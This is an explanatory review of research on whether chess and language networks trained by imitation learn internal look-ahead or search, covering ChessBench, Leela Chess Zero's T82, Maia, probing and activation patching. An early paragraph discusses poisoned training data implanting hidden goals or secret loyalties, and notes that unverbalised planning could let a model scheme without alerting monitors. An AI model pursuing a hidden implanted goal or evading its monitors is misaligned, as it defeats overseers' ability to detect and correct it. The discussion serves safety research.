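# Evidence that networks trained purely by imitation learn internal planning and search

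## Imitation training, planning, and how to look for a plan inside a network

A neural network can learn to act by imitating a record of what somebody did, such as the moves of several million chess games or a large share of the text on the internet. Engineers adjust the network until it reproduces the record as closely as possible. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spend their first stage of training this way, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. The engineers don't ask the network to think ahead, but researchers who study the inside of such networks have reported cases in which a network computes a later move or word early and its present output depends on the result. Other researchers have proposed much more mundane explanations for similar evidence. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because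 people use "planning" to mean several different things.

### Copying versus trial and error

Imitation training means supervised training to reproduce recorded outputs (moves, evaluations, text), with no reward for the results of the network's own actions. Its simplest form goes by the name of behavioural cloning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions. The network takes a situation s and gives a probability to each possible action. In chess, a network that does this for moves is a policy network. The training program then looks up the recorded action a and computes a loss:

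loss = −log P(a | s)

The loss is about 0.69 if the network gave the recorded move a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave the move a probability of 0.01. The program averages this loss over the recorded pairs, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the average. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) use the same loss for a chess network that copies an engine's preferred move. They also train networks to copy the engine's estimate of the chance of winning, which they divide into 128 bins so that they can use a similar loss. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token.

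Reinforcement learning works on the network's own actions. The network plays a move, the game goes on, and a reward at the end (a win, say) makes the actions that led to it more probable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned from games against itself. An imitator never observes a reward, and, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress, the "expert" it copies can be any player at all, with no assumption that the player is good. When the recorded player blunders, the network lowers its loss by predicting the blunder. (Small copying errors can also carry an imitator into situations its data never covered, a problem with a theory of its own.)

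How much harm poisoned training data could do depends on whether imitation teaches only habits or also planning. Someone who can alter a model's training data but not its reward might try to give the model an aim that its users don't know of. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, treats poisoned data as the main route for this kind of tampering. Outsiders who plant text on the public internet cannot control whether it survives filtering, and the report leaves open whether so blunt a method could instil a sophisticated loyalty. Insiders with access to the later, private training sets could be more precise, and companies may underestimate them. A model that learned only habits should show the implanted goal only in situations much like the poisoned examples, but one that learned to plan towards the goal might pursue it by means that no example showed. Hanna and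 Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that unverbalised planning could also let a model scheme without alerting its monitors.

### Why copying could lead to planning at all

Whether planning is useful to a network trained by imitation depends on whom it imitates. A chess player who calculates will sometimes play a move that looks terrible and makes sense only because of what comes three moves later. Calculating ahead is one way a network could work out that such a move is likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar possibility for human behaviour in general, which is that predicting it may require running a process similar to human judgment.

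The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this further in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. He argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The page's author picked the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and must factor it to predict what follows. Much ordinary text poses a milder version of this problem, since authors spend hours revising what a model has to predict token by token.

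The main reply, made in the comments under the essay, is that knowing what the loss would favour is very little help in predicting what a network of limited size will learn. This seems right. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they can't do it. A network reduces its loss wherever that is easiest and may never learn to handle the hard cases (Yudkowsky himself grants that no GPT will factor large numbers this way). So the argument shows that imitation doesn't rule out planning and creates some pressure towards it.

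There is also reason to think the pressure to plan is weak, because a model's mistakes during imitation training don't change the text it sees next. To write "an" rather than "a" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," a model needs some information about the coming noun. But if it gets the article wrong during training, it is penalized only at that token. The recorded text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they must continue from the "a" they wrote.

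### Heuristic, look-ahead, search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a position that illustrates the distinctions. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 with checkmate.

A network could find the knight move by a heuristic, a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation without working out consequences. For example, a certain arrangement of pieces around the king may often have gone with a knight sacrifice in the training games. The network could instead use look-ahead, which means it internally represents the rook arriving on h4 and gives the knight move a high probability because of that. Search requires more than look-ahead, because the network must follow several first moves, such as the sacrifice and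 a quiet rook move, each with its likely replies, and choose by comparing the positions they lead to.

All three produce the same move. The boundary between the first two is also less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a rich enough stock of patterns about rooks and open files starts to look like a short calculation. The distinction is still useful because people often confuse three claims: that a network holds information about the future, that it uses this information, and that it compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues claim that their network uses information about the future, and say they did not test whether it compares alternatives.

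Hubinger and colleagues, who are interested in networks that end up with goals of their own, define an "optimizer" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but only its designer did any searching.

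### What goes on inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens as input. The tokens are pieces of text in a language model, and the 64 squares of the board in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, which is from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Each token gets a list of numbers (768 in Leela), and a fixed series of layers (15 in Leela) updates the lists, one layer at a time. The numbers at any stage are the network's activations, and a token's list, as it is updated from layer to layer, is its residual stream. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

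Each layer has one part that processes every token separately and another, called attention, that moves information between tokens. Attention consists of several heads. For every pair of tokens, each head computes a weight that determines how much of the information at one token is added to the other. For example, a head could carry what the network has computed about h4 to g6.

The fixed number of layers limits how many sequential reasoning steps a network can perform in a single forward pass. A language model partly overcomes this limit by writing, since each token it produces becomes input for the next pass. Inside a language model, information moves between positions only through attention, which runs from earlier tokens to later ones. A plan that forms at one word can therefore reach later words only through attention or through the text written in between. In Leela, information flows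 between squares in both directions.

The attention channel makes next-token training less short-sighted than it sounds. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate three routes by which training shapes the computation at a given token:

- The error on the very next token shapes it directly.
- Errors on later tokens shape it too, because later positions draw on its activations. This is "pre-caching".
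- The network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that pays off in one place also turns up where it is useless.

Blocking the second route in a tiny model trained on children's stories raised its loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although the model learned simple grammar about as well as before. So plain imitation of text rewards some preparation for later. That preparation may not be a plan, since keeping track of how far along the story is would also count as preparation.

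### Three grades of evidence

Good behaviour is the weakest grade of evidence for planning. Ruoss and colleagues can rule out memorisation as an explanation of their network's chess, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, but this doesn't rule out a large collection of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that even arithmetic, which looks like the textbook case of following an algorithm, can come from such a collection. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites their work to balance discoveries of learned algorithms.

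The next grade is information that a probe can recover. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact, such as the move two turns ahead, from the network's activations. The probe might learn to compute the fact itself, so Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. If the probe succeeds on the trained network and mostly fails on the random one, the information came from the network's training.

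But a network can contain information about the future without having a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably be used to predict the 12 from the model's activations at 6, because anything that encodes "we are at 6 and going up in twos" also determines the 12. The model doesn't need the 12 to write 8, so it would still write 8 next if you could delete every trace of 12 and leave the rule alone.

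Wu and colleagues, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), call this the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token also happen to be informative about later ones. Their experiments favoured breadcrumbs over pre-caching in small models like GPT-2, but pre-caching became noticeable in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They found that the features most useful for reading off tokens up to five places ahead tended to affect mainly the next token, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The same caution applies to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), where models trained on path-finding carried a lot of information about distant tokens, while models trained on an artificial grammar carried it mostly about the next few. These results measure shared information, which is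 not enough on its own to show planning.

The strongest evidence comes from intervention. In activation patching, researchers take a position such as the knight sacrifice and a near-copy with one small change that makes the sacrifice fail. They run the network on both, then run it on the original again, this time replacing the activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered position and letting the pass continue. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information the choice depended on. If it doesn't change, either those activations didn't matter or the network had the same information elsewhere.

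Hanna and Ameisen show that the last two grades can differ widely. They gave language models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model had written a word, a probe could often predict which of four common animals it would choose, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually its animal didn't change. A plan may still have existed, since the model could draw on the earlier tokens of the original prompt, but the result shows that the probe's success was poor evidence for one. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an early representation causes the later word (forward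 planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

Steering is a blunter intervention, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations during a run to push the model towards a concept, then observe what changes. A large enough push will change almost any behavior, so for a fair test they should compare the effect with that of pushes in random directions. Even then, success shows that the network can act on the concept but only suggests that it normally does.

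Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used all of these tools except patching on Maia-2, a network that imitates human chess players at eleven rating levels. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. Yet at ratings below 1200 the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time. Steering along relevant features raised that to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random directions, and retraining only the output layer raised it to 82.8%. The 14.4% is low partly because of how they picked the positions, and the retrained layer had the best moves as its target, so the results show what can be recovered from the network. The concepts also describe the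 present board, so none of this tests look-ahead directly. It does show that a network trained by imitation can carry knowledge its moves don't reflect.

None of these methods can show search when applied to a single line of play. To show search, a researcher would have to alter the network's representation of one line and find that the network switches to another for the right reason.

### Whom the network copies

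Maia-2 plays badly on request because it learned from people who play badly. "Purely by imitation" means something different for each kind of teacher.

Some networks are trained to imitate a teacher that searches. Ruoss and colleagues labelled positions from ten million human games using Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, which had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. The Leela network whose internals Jenner and colleagues examined was trained, with supervised learning, on the search results of an earlier Leela model. Neither student was trained on rewards of its own, but every label was the result of a search, and Leela's teacher came from a line of engines built on self-play. Because the student is trained on the results of the search and not its steps, any look-ahead found inside it is something it developed itself, though under about as much pressure to do so as imitation can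 apply. The form of the label matters too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation proper, where the learner gets only the chosen action, from distillation, where it gets the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the actions and so also learns which alternatives the teacher nearly chose.

People plan, but imperfectly. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes how chess players think of candidate moves, imagine the replies, judge the resulting positions and then choose. To match human play in a simpler board game, the cognitive model in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* combines search with random noise and a tendency to overlook features of the board. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* builds on estimates from practised players of a four-in-a-row game,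 which correspond to a search about five moves deep. Records of human play therefore contain the results of shallow, error-prone search. *Chessformer* (2026) distinguishes networks that match human moves at a given rating from those that distil a strong engine, and only the second kind has a teacher that reliably calculates well. Ordinary text is similar to the human games, since its writers had plans of some sort for a rhyme, an argument or a program, but the text records only the finished words.

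Finally, networks can be trained on games that neither side is trying to win. Researchers often train small transformers on games of Othello, a board game, in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The best possible predictor of these moves needs to know which ones are legal now. A world model, meaning an internal representation of the board, helps with that. Look-ahead would also need something like this representation, but working out what a good player would do next doesn't help predict random moves.

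## Chess transformers trained on engine evaluations and on human games

Looking ahead would help a network predict a strong chess engine's evaluations, though it would not help with predicting random Othello moves. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such evaluations to test how much of an engine's search a network can learn from its results alone.

Training a network to predict an engine's evaluations without searching is called "amortized" planning. For each decision, an engine such as Stockfish follows a great many possible continuations, evaluates the positions they end in, and works backwards to a value for the move on the board. The trained network instead puts every position, easy or hard, through the same fixed number of layers. Training has compressed the results of many searches into one fixed computation, but we can't tell from this what the computation consists of.

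The ChessBench dataset comes from ten million games on Lichess, a free chess site. It holds about 530 million different positions and 15.3 billion evaluations of individual moves, each given as a percentage chance of winning. A single copy of the chess engine Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce the evaluations.

### Three things to copy

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three targets, and each gives a different way of choosing a move. Take the position in which White wins by sacrificing a knight on g6, with some made-up numbers:

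- A state-value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning for the side to move. To choose, a program tries every legal move on a copy of the board, runs the network on each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If Black's chances are 3% after the sacrifice and 45% after a quiet rook move, the program plays the sacrifice.
- An action-value network takes a position together with one legal move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program runs it once per legal move, typically about 30 times, and picks the highest estimate (97% for the sacrifice against 55% for the rook move).
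- A behavioural-cloning network is a policy network whose only label in training is Stockfish's favourite move. The program plays the move with the highest probability.

With the two value networks, a line of ordinary code outside the network compares the alternatives. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes the method as a one-ply value lookup, where a ply is one move by one side. The action-value network evaluates one move per run and does not need to consider the others. Only the behavioural cloning network chooses a move in a single forward pass.

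Cloning is also the weakest of the three. In tests with small networks trained on a million games, the action-value version solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value version 77.5% and the cloning version 65.7%. Part of this gap comes from the amount of data, since each position yields about 30 action values but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on the same 40 million examples, the two value networks performed equally well, and the cloning network was still about 250 rating points behind.

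They suspect that the labels are the cause, because a label that gives only the best move contains no information about how good the other moves were. A Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested is consistent with this. It learned from the share of a search spent on each move, and it solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles with one pass per move, though it differs from the DeepMind networks in many other ways. Comparing moves outside the network may also matter, because a network that evaluates the position after a move needs to look ahead one step less than a network that must propose the move.

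### How strong the copies are

The main networks predict action values and have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues played them against several engines and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found the whole sequence of moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
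| 136M network | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270M network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the puzzles, the 270M network nearly matches AlphaZero with search. It is about 410 Elo points behind Stockfish, its teacher, so Stockfish should score roughly nine points in ten games against it.

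The network built by Ruoss and colleagues attracted the most attention for its rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level. It rated only 2299 against other programs on the site. They suggest the gap arises because humans resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet and so have poorly matched ratings, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. I would also be wary of small differences in such ratings.

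*CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess network that follows style instructions in plain language, rated the 136M and 270M networks against a weakened Stockfish. The 136M network was rated 2584 and the 270M network 2505.

With only 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfit, meaning that they fit the training positions but did worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more, this stopped and larger networks did better. Giving Stockfish, the teacher, ten times as much thinking time barely changed the puzzle score of a 9-million-parameter network (84.0% before, 83.3% after), so the limit seems to lie in the network being trained.

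Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, because a network might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Search would need depth, but so would building complicated patterns out of simple ones. The dip at 4 layers also suggests that single training runs are noisy. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the DeepMind networks with a thirtieth of the computation by building the geometry of the board into the attention mechanism.

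### Where the copy falls short

Some of the failures come from the labels. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but ChessBench records every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore look equally good, and the network may start on one and switch to the other a move later because it has no record of its earlier choices. In won positions, it sometimes failed to make progress and drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network gave all five a more than 99% chance of winning. This gave the network a small amount of help from search in positions where following through on a plan would matter. The network also can't detect an upcoming draw by repetition, because its input leaves out the earlier positions.

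Other failures look more like a lack of calculation. Strong players who reviewed the 270M network's games admired its long-term sacrifices, but attributed most of its losses against programs to one tactical blunder per game.

The networks also do worse in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, the 9M network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. The pieces move almost as usual, so a player that searched would lose much less. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270M cloning network on ChessBench after removing every position with an impossible-looking set of pieces, such as three white queens. On such boards the network still made legal moves about 97% of the time, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary boards.

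That drop probably exaggerates the problem, because a player with three queens usually has many winning moves besides the one Stockfish picks. On puzzles with a single good move, the unfamiliar pieces lowered agreement only from 70.5% to 67.7%, so what the network learned isn't closely tied to the positions in its data. In whole games of the variants, however, it was still weaker than programs that search.

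### What strength can show

As with whole games, memorisation can't explain the puzzle scores, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occur in the training data. But heuristics could still explain them. A network might learn thousands of patterns about exposed kings, undefended pieces and open files, then weight and combine them into a good evaluation of a new position.

Miłosz and colleagues tested their Leela network on forced mates of different lengths, requiring a correct move at every step. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Some decline is inevitable because longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, but the network also gets worse at finding the first move. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after a correct first move, so dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives a rough accuracy of 75% for the first move alone. The same calculation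 gives 99% for the first move of a mate in two. Either a limited range of look-ahead or patterns that become less reliable further from the mate could produce this decline, so it doesn't establish whether the network looks ahead.

Puzzle scores don't reliably measure playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points. They also argue that search results are a poor training target for a network that will play without search. The best move found by search may be a bad move for a player who can't calculate the follow-up, and the network's mistakes lead it into positions that the searching teacher would have avoided.

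### Pins inside the 270M network

If playing strength can't distinguish calculation from pattern recognition, the next step is to look inside the network. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined how the 270M network handles absolute pins internally. A piece is in an absolute pin when it can't legally move because it shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen.

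A linear probe detected pins from the network's activations much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or on random labels. The study then calculated the average difference in activations between positions with and without a pin. Shifting the network's activations along that direction changed its value predictions. The study calls this patching, although it is closer to steering. Taken alone, these results suggest that the network represents pins and uses that representation.

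Two further checks weakened this interpretation. The first used a placebo, a direction for whether a king is in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, with or without a pin. This direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, yet a shift of the same size along it changed the output more. A comparison with random directions would have missed this, because they usually don't represent anything in the network, while the placebo carried related chess information. The change in output from the pin direction was therefore poor evidence that the network was responding to pins in particular.

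The other check was whether the intervention changed the recommended move. It rarely did, even though it often pushed a prediction from one win-percentage bin into another. If the intervention lowers the estimate for every legal move by about four points, for example, every prediction may land in a new bin while the best move stays the same. Counting changed bins would then suggest a large causal effect on a network whose play is almost unaffected. The probe also worked best at a different layer from the one where the intervention had the most effect, so the layer where a fact is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where it most affects the output.

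Interventions are still useful, but the strength of a patching result depends on which alternative explanations it rules out and which output it measures. For a claim about planning, that output should be the choice of move. Pins, like the concepts probed in Maia-2, are also features of the current board, so a test of look-ahead has to intervene on the representation of a future move, as Jenner and colleagues did in Leela.

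### Outplaying the people it copies

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network trained on human games can play better than the people who played them, despite the mistakes in those games, and that the improvement does not come from calculating moves ahead.

Suppose a position has one good move and six blunders. Every player in the data finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a blunder at random, so each blunder turns up 10% of the time. A perfect imitator assigns the moves these same probabilities, and a program that samples from them plays exactly as well as the players.

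But the program can lower the sampling temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. Before rescaling, the good move then has 0.16 and the blunders have 0.06 in total, so the program plays the good move 73% of the time. At 0.25 the figure is about 98%, and near zero the program always plays the good move, although no player in the data finds it even half the time. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which removes the players' errors because they are spread over many different moves.

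The vote fails if the errors aren't independent. If 60% of the players fall for the same trap, the program at low temperature falls for it every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplest setting the low temperature is necessary. If k players contribute equally, a perfect imitator f reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

R(f) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

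Without a change in sampling temperature, the imitator's performance is an average of the players' performance, so it can't beat the best player. At a low temperature it can beat the best player, for example when each player is good in different kinds of position and plays randomly in the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network can outplay the people it imitates, using 50-million-parameter transformers trained on the text of Lichess games, with no view of the board. Adam Karvonen had found traces of both the board and the players' skill inside a similar model, Chess-GPT. Three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its data, which had less diverse moves in the common positions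 where they could measure diversity. For the network trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that it mostly removes occasional blunders.

No step of the vote involves a future position. With enough games that reached the same position, a person could take the vote by counting the moves played. But most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether it uses look-ahead to do so. It does show that a network's playing better than the players it learned from is not evidence of planning, and Zhang and colleagues say that they show only the "denoising of errors". *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates this denoising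 from skill selection and from skill generalisation, in which a model combines the strengths of different experts into an ability none of them had. Skill generalisation would be more interesting here, but it doesn't require look-ahead either.

### Predicting what people play

Other researchers want networks to reproduce human mistakes. The original Maia, from 2020, was a set of networks, each predicting the moves of players in one rating band. Maia-2 replaced them with a single network. *Chessformer* introduced its successor, Maia-3, in 2026. With 79 million parameters, Maia-3 predicts the exact human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test.

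Another network, Allie, has 355 million parameters and can run with or without an explicit search. The search raises its accuracy at predicting human moves only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%. Either the network has already learned most of what the search would add, or human moves depend little on the kind of calculation the search performs.

Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, partly because people form plans and their recent moves reveal them. This makes it harder to tell whether such a network plans, since it might represent a player's future move because the player has been visibly preparing it. The network could then represent the player's plan without calculating ahead itself.

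A network trained to imitate human chess players can blunder less than they do under time pressure if it has no access to the clock. The Maia networks' training data excludes moves made with little time left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) included such moves and trained two networks that were matched except that only one had access to the clock. Access raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points when less than 5% of the starting time remained. In those low-time positions, humans blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first network the same positions with a false clock reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate dropped to 9.0%.

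People short of time play worse partly because they have no time to calculate. The network runs through the same layers however much time is left on the clock, so it reproduces the effect of calculating less with the same amount of computation available. A network could likewise reproduce some of the effects of calculating more without calculating.

*Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, a 2026 analysis of the smallest version of Maia-3, gives a second example of how causal evidence can be misinterpreted. It examines an attention head that seemed to detect knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Switching off this head lowered the network's score for forking moves by 2.78 on average, while switching off any other head in the layer changed it by no more than 0.14. But switching it off made almost no difference to the scores of pawn forks. Among other knight moves, the head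 raised the scores of those that made real threats and lowered the scores of pointless ones. The original measurement was sound, but the head had been wrongly labeled a "fork detector" because every earlier test had used a knight. The head may be estimating what a knight move will achieve or applying a good rule about which squares are worth attacking, and switching it off can't distinguish between these.

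## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero's policy network

Pins and forks are features of the present board, so even a full explanation of how a network handles them would not show whether it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues looked directly for future moves in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

How far this network counts as an imitator is debatable. In normal use, Leela combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search tries out the suggested moves, evaluates hundreds of positions, and returns most often to the lines that turn out well. In the AlphaZero method, as *Chessformer* describes it, the engine plays against itself using this search, and the network then learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won. The improved network makes the next round of searches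 better, and the cycle repeats.

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a version trained outside this cycle, only on an earlier model's searches. None of T82's own games influenced its training, so it meets the definition of imitation training. But the distinction is small, because a network inside the cycle also learns to match search results, and Jenner and colleagues call the two objectives similar. The earlier model was also a strong searcher, so look-ahead inside T82 would be only weak evidence that networks trained to copy human games or ordinary text develop it too.

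T82 normally receives the last eight positions, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current one, because they needed to alter positions and inventing altered histories would have been hard. Its playing strength stayed the same. The fine-tuned network can't pick up a plan already under way from earlier positions, which is a concern with Maia-3.

### A board of 64 tokens

T82 has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, and 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. It chooses a move in one forward pass. T82 solves puzzles about as well as DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached a rating above 2600.

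Each of the 64 squares is a token with its own residual stream. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that Leela's older networks passed information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. Attention can move that information in one step. The developers also built some chess geometry into T82's input, which lists, for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

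The output is what makes this network convenient to study. Every possible move gets a score from just two squares, the source s and the target t:

score(s → t) = a(s) · b(t)

The lists of numbers a(s) and b(t) are computed from the final activations on the source and target squares, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A softmax then turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. So by the last layer, any information that favours moving a knight to g6 has to be stored on g6 or on the knight's current square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers store information about future moves in the same way, with a later rook move to h4 represented on h4. If the guess had been wrong, changing the activations on h4 would have had little effect on the network's output.

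### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The running example is the knight sacrifice on g6. When the pawn takes the knight, it opens the file in front of the king on h8, and the white rook mates by moving from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's move separately, so the knight move is first, the capture second and the rook move third.

Most positions don't need calculation, and an early attempt with ordinary Lichess puzzles gave noisy results. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a second, much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters as a filter. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, and applied three rules:

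- The weak network must give each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, which removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve.
- T82 must give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network must give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there is one obvious continuation to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The second rule is needed because a network that gets a puzzle wrong may be following some other, unknown line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later applied the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela solves internally but answers wrongly. The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, from 47% to 83%.

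For each puzzle, activation patching needs a nearly identical position in which the winning move no longer works. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept a candidate only if the change cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's probability for it. Of the remaining candidates, it chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. In the running puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the black king. A change there matters much more to a player who has seen the mate coming than to one who judges by general appearance.

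### Patching h4

Jenner and colleagues then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the winning move. For a probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If patching lowers them by 1.88, the new probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The same reduction takes a 90% probability to about 58%.

In the running puzzle, patching h6 does the most damage in the early layers and patching g6 does the most in the late layers. Both results are expected, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. In the middle layers, patching h4 does the most damage. The rook will move to h4 two moves later, although the square is empty now and the move under consideration doesn't go there.

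Across the dataset, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked for having the largest effect.

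Jenner and colleagues found no comparable trace of the opponent's reply. Patching the reply's target square had little effect when the other moves went to different squares. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much processing. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network should not make it rate the first move lower.

Patching shows that T82's choice depends on information stored at h4 in the middle layers, but not whether that information means "the rook will go here" or something vaguer, such as "this square matters for the attack".

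### From h4 to g6

If T82 uses the future rook move to choose the knight move, some part of the network has to carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of all 360 attention heads, one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. Its position fits the earlier result that, at about that depth, the third move's square stops mattering and the first move's square starts to matter instead.

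With 64 squares, each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one carrying information from the third move's target to the first move's target (h4 to g6 in this example). Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

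Deleting a single attention weight can spoil a solution, even though a forward pass involves about 1.5 million of them. In almost nine puzzles out of ten, however, the deletion did less damage than that, so L12H12 can't be the only route by which information about the third move reaches the first.

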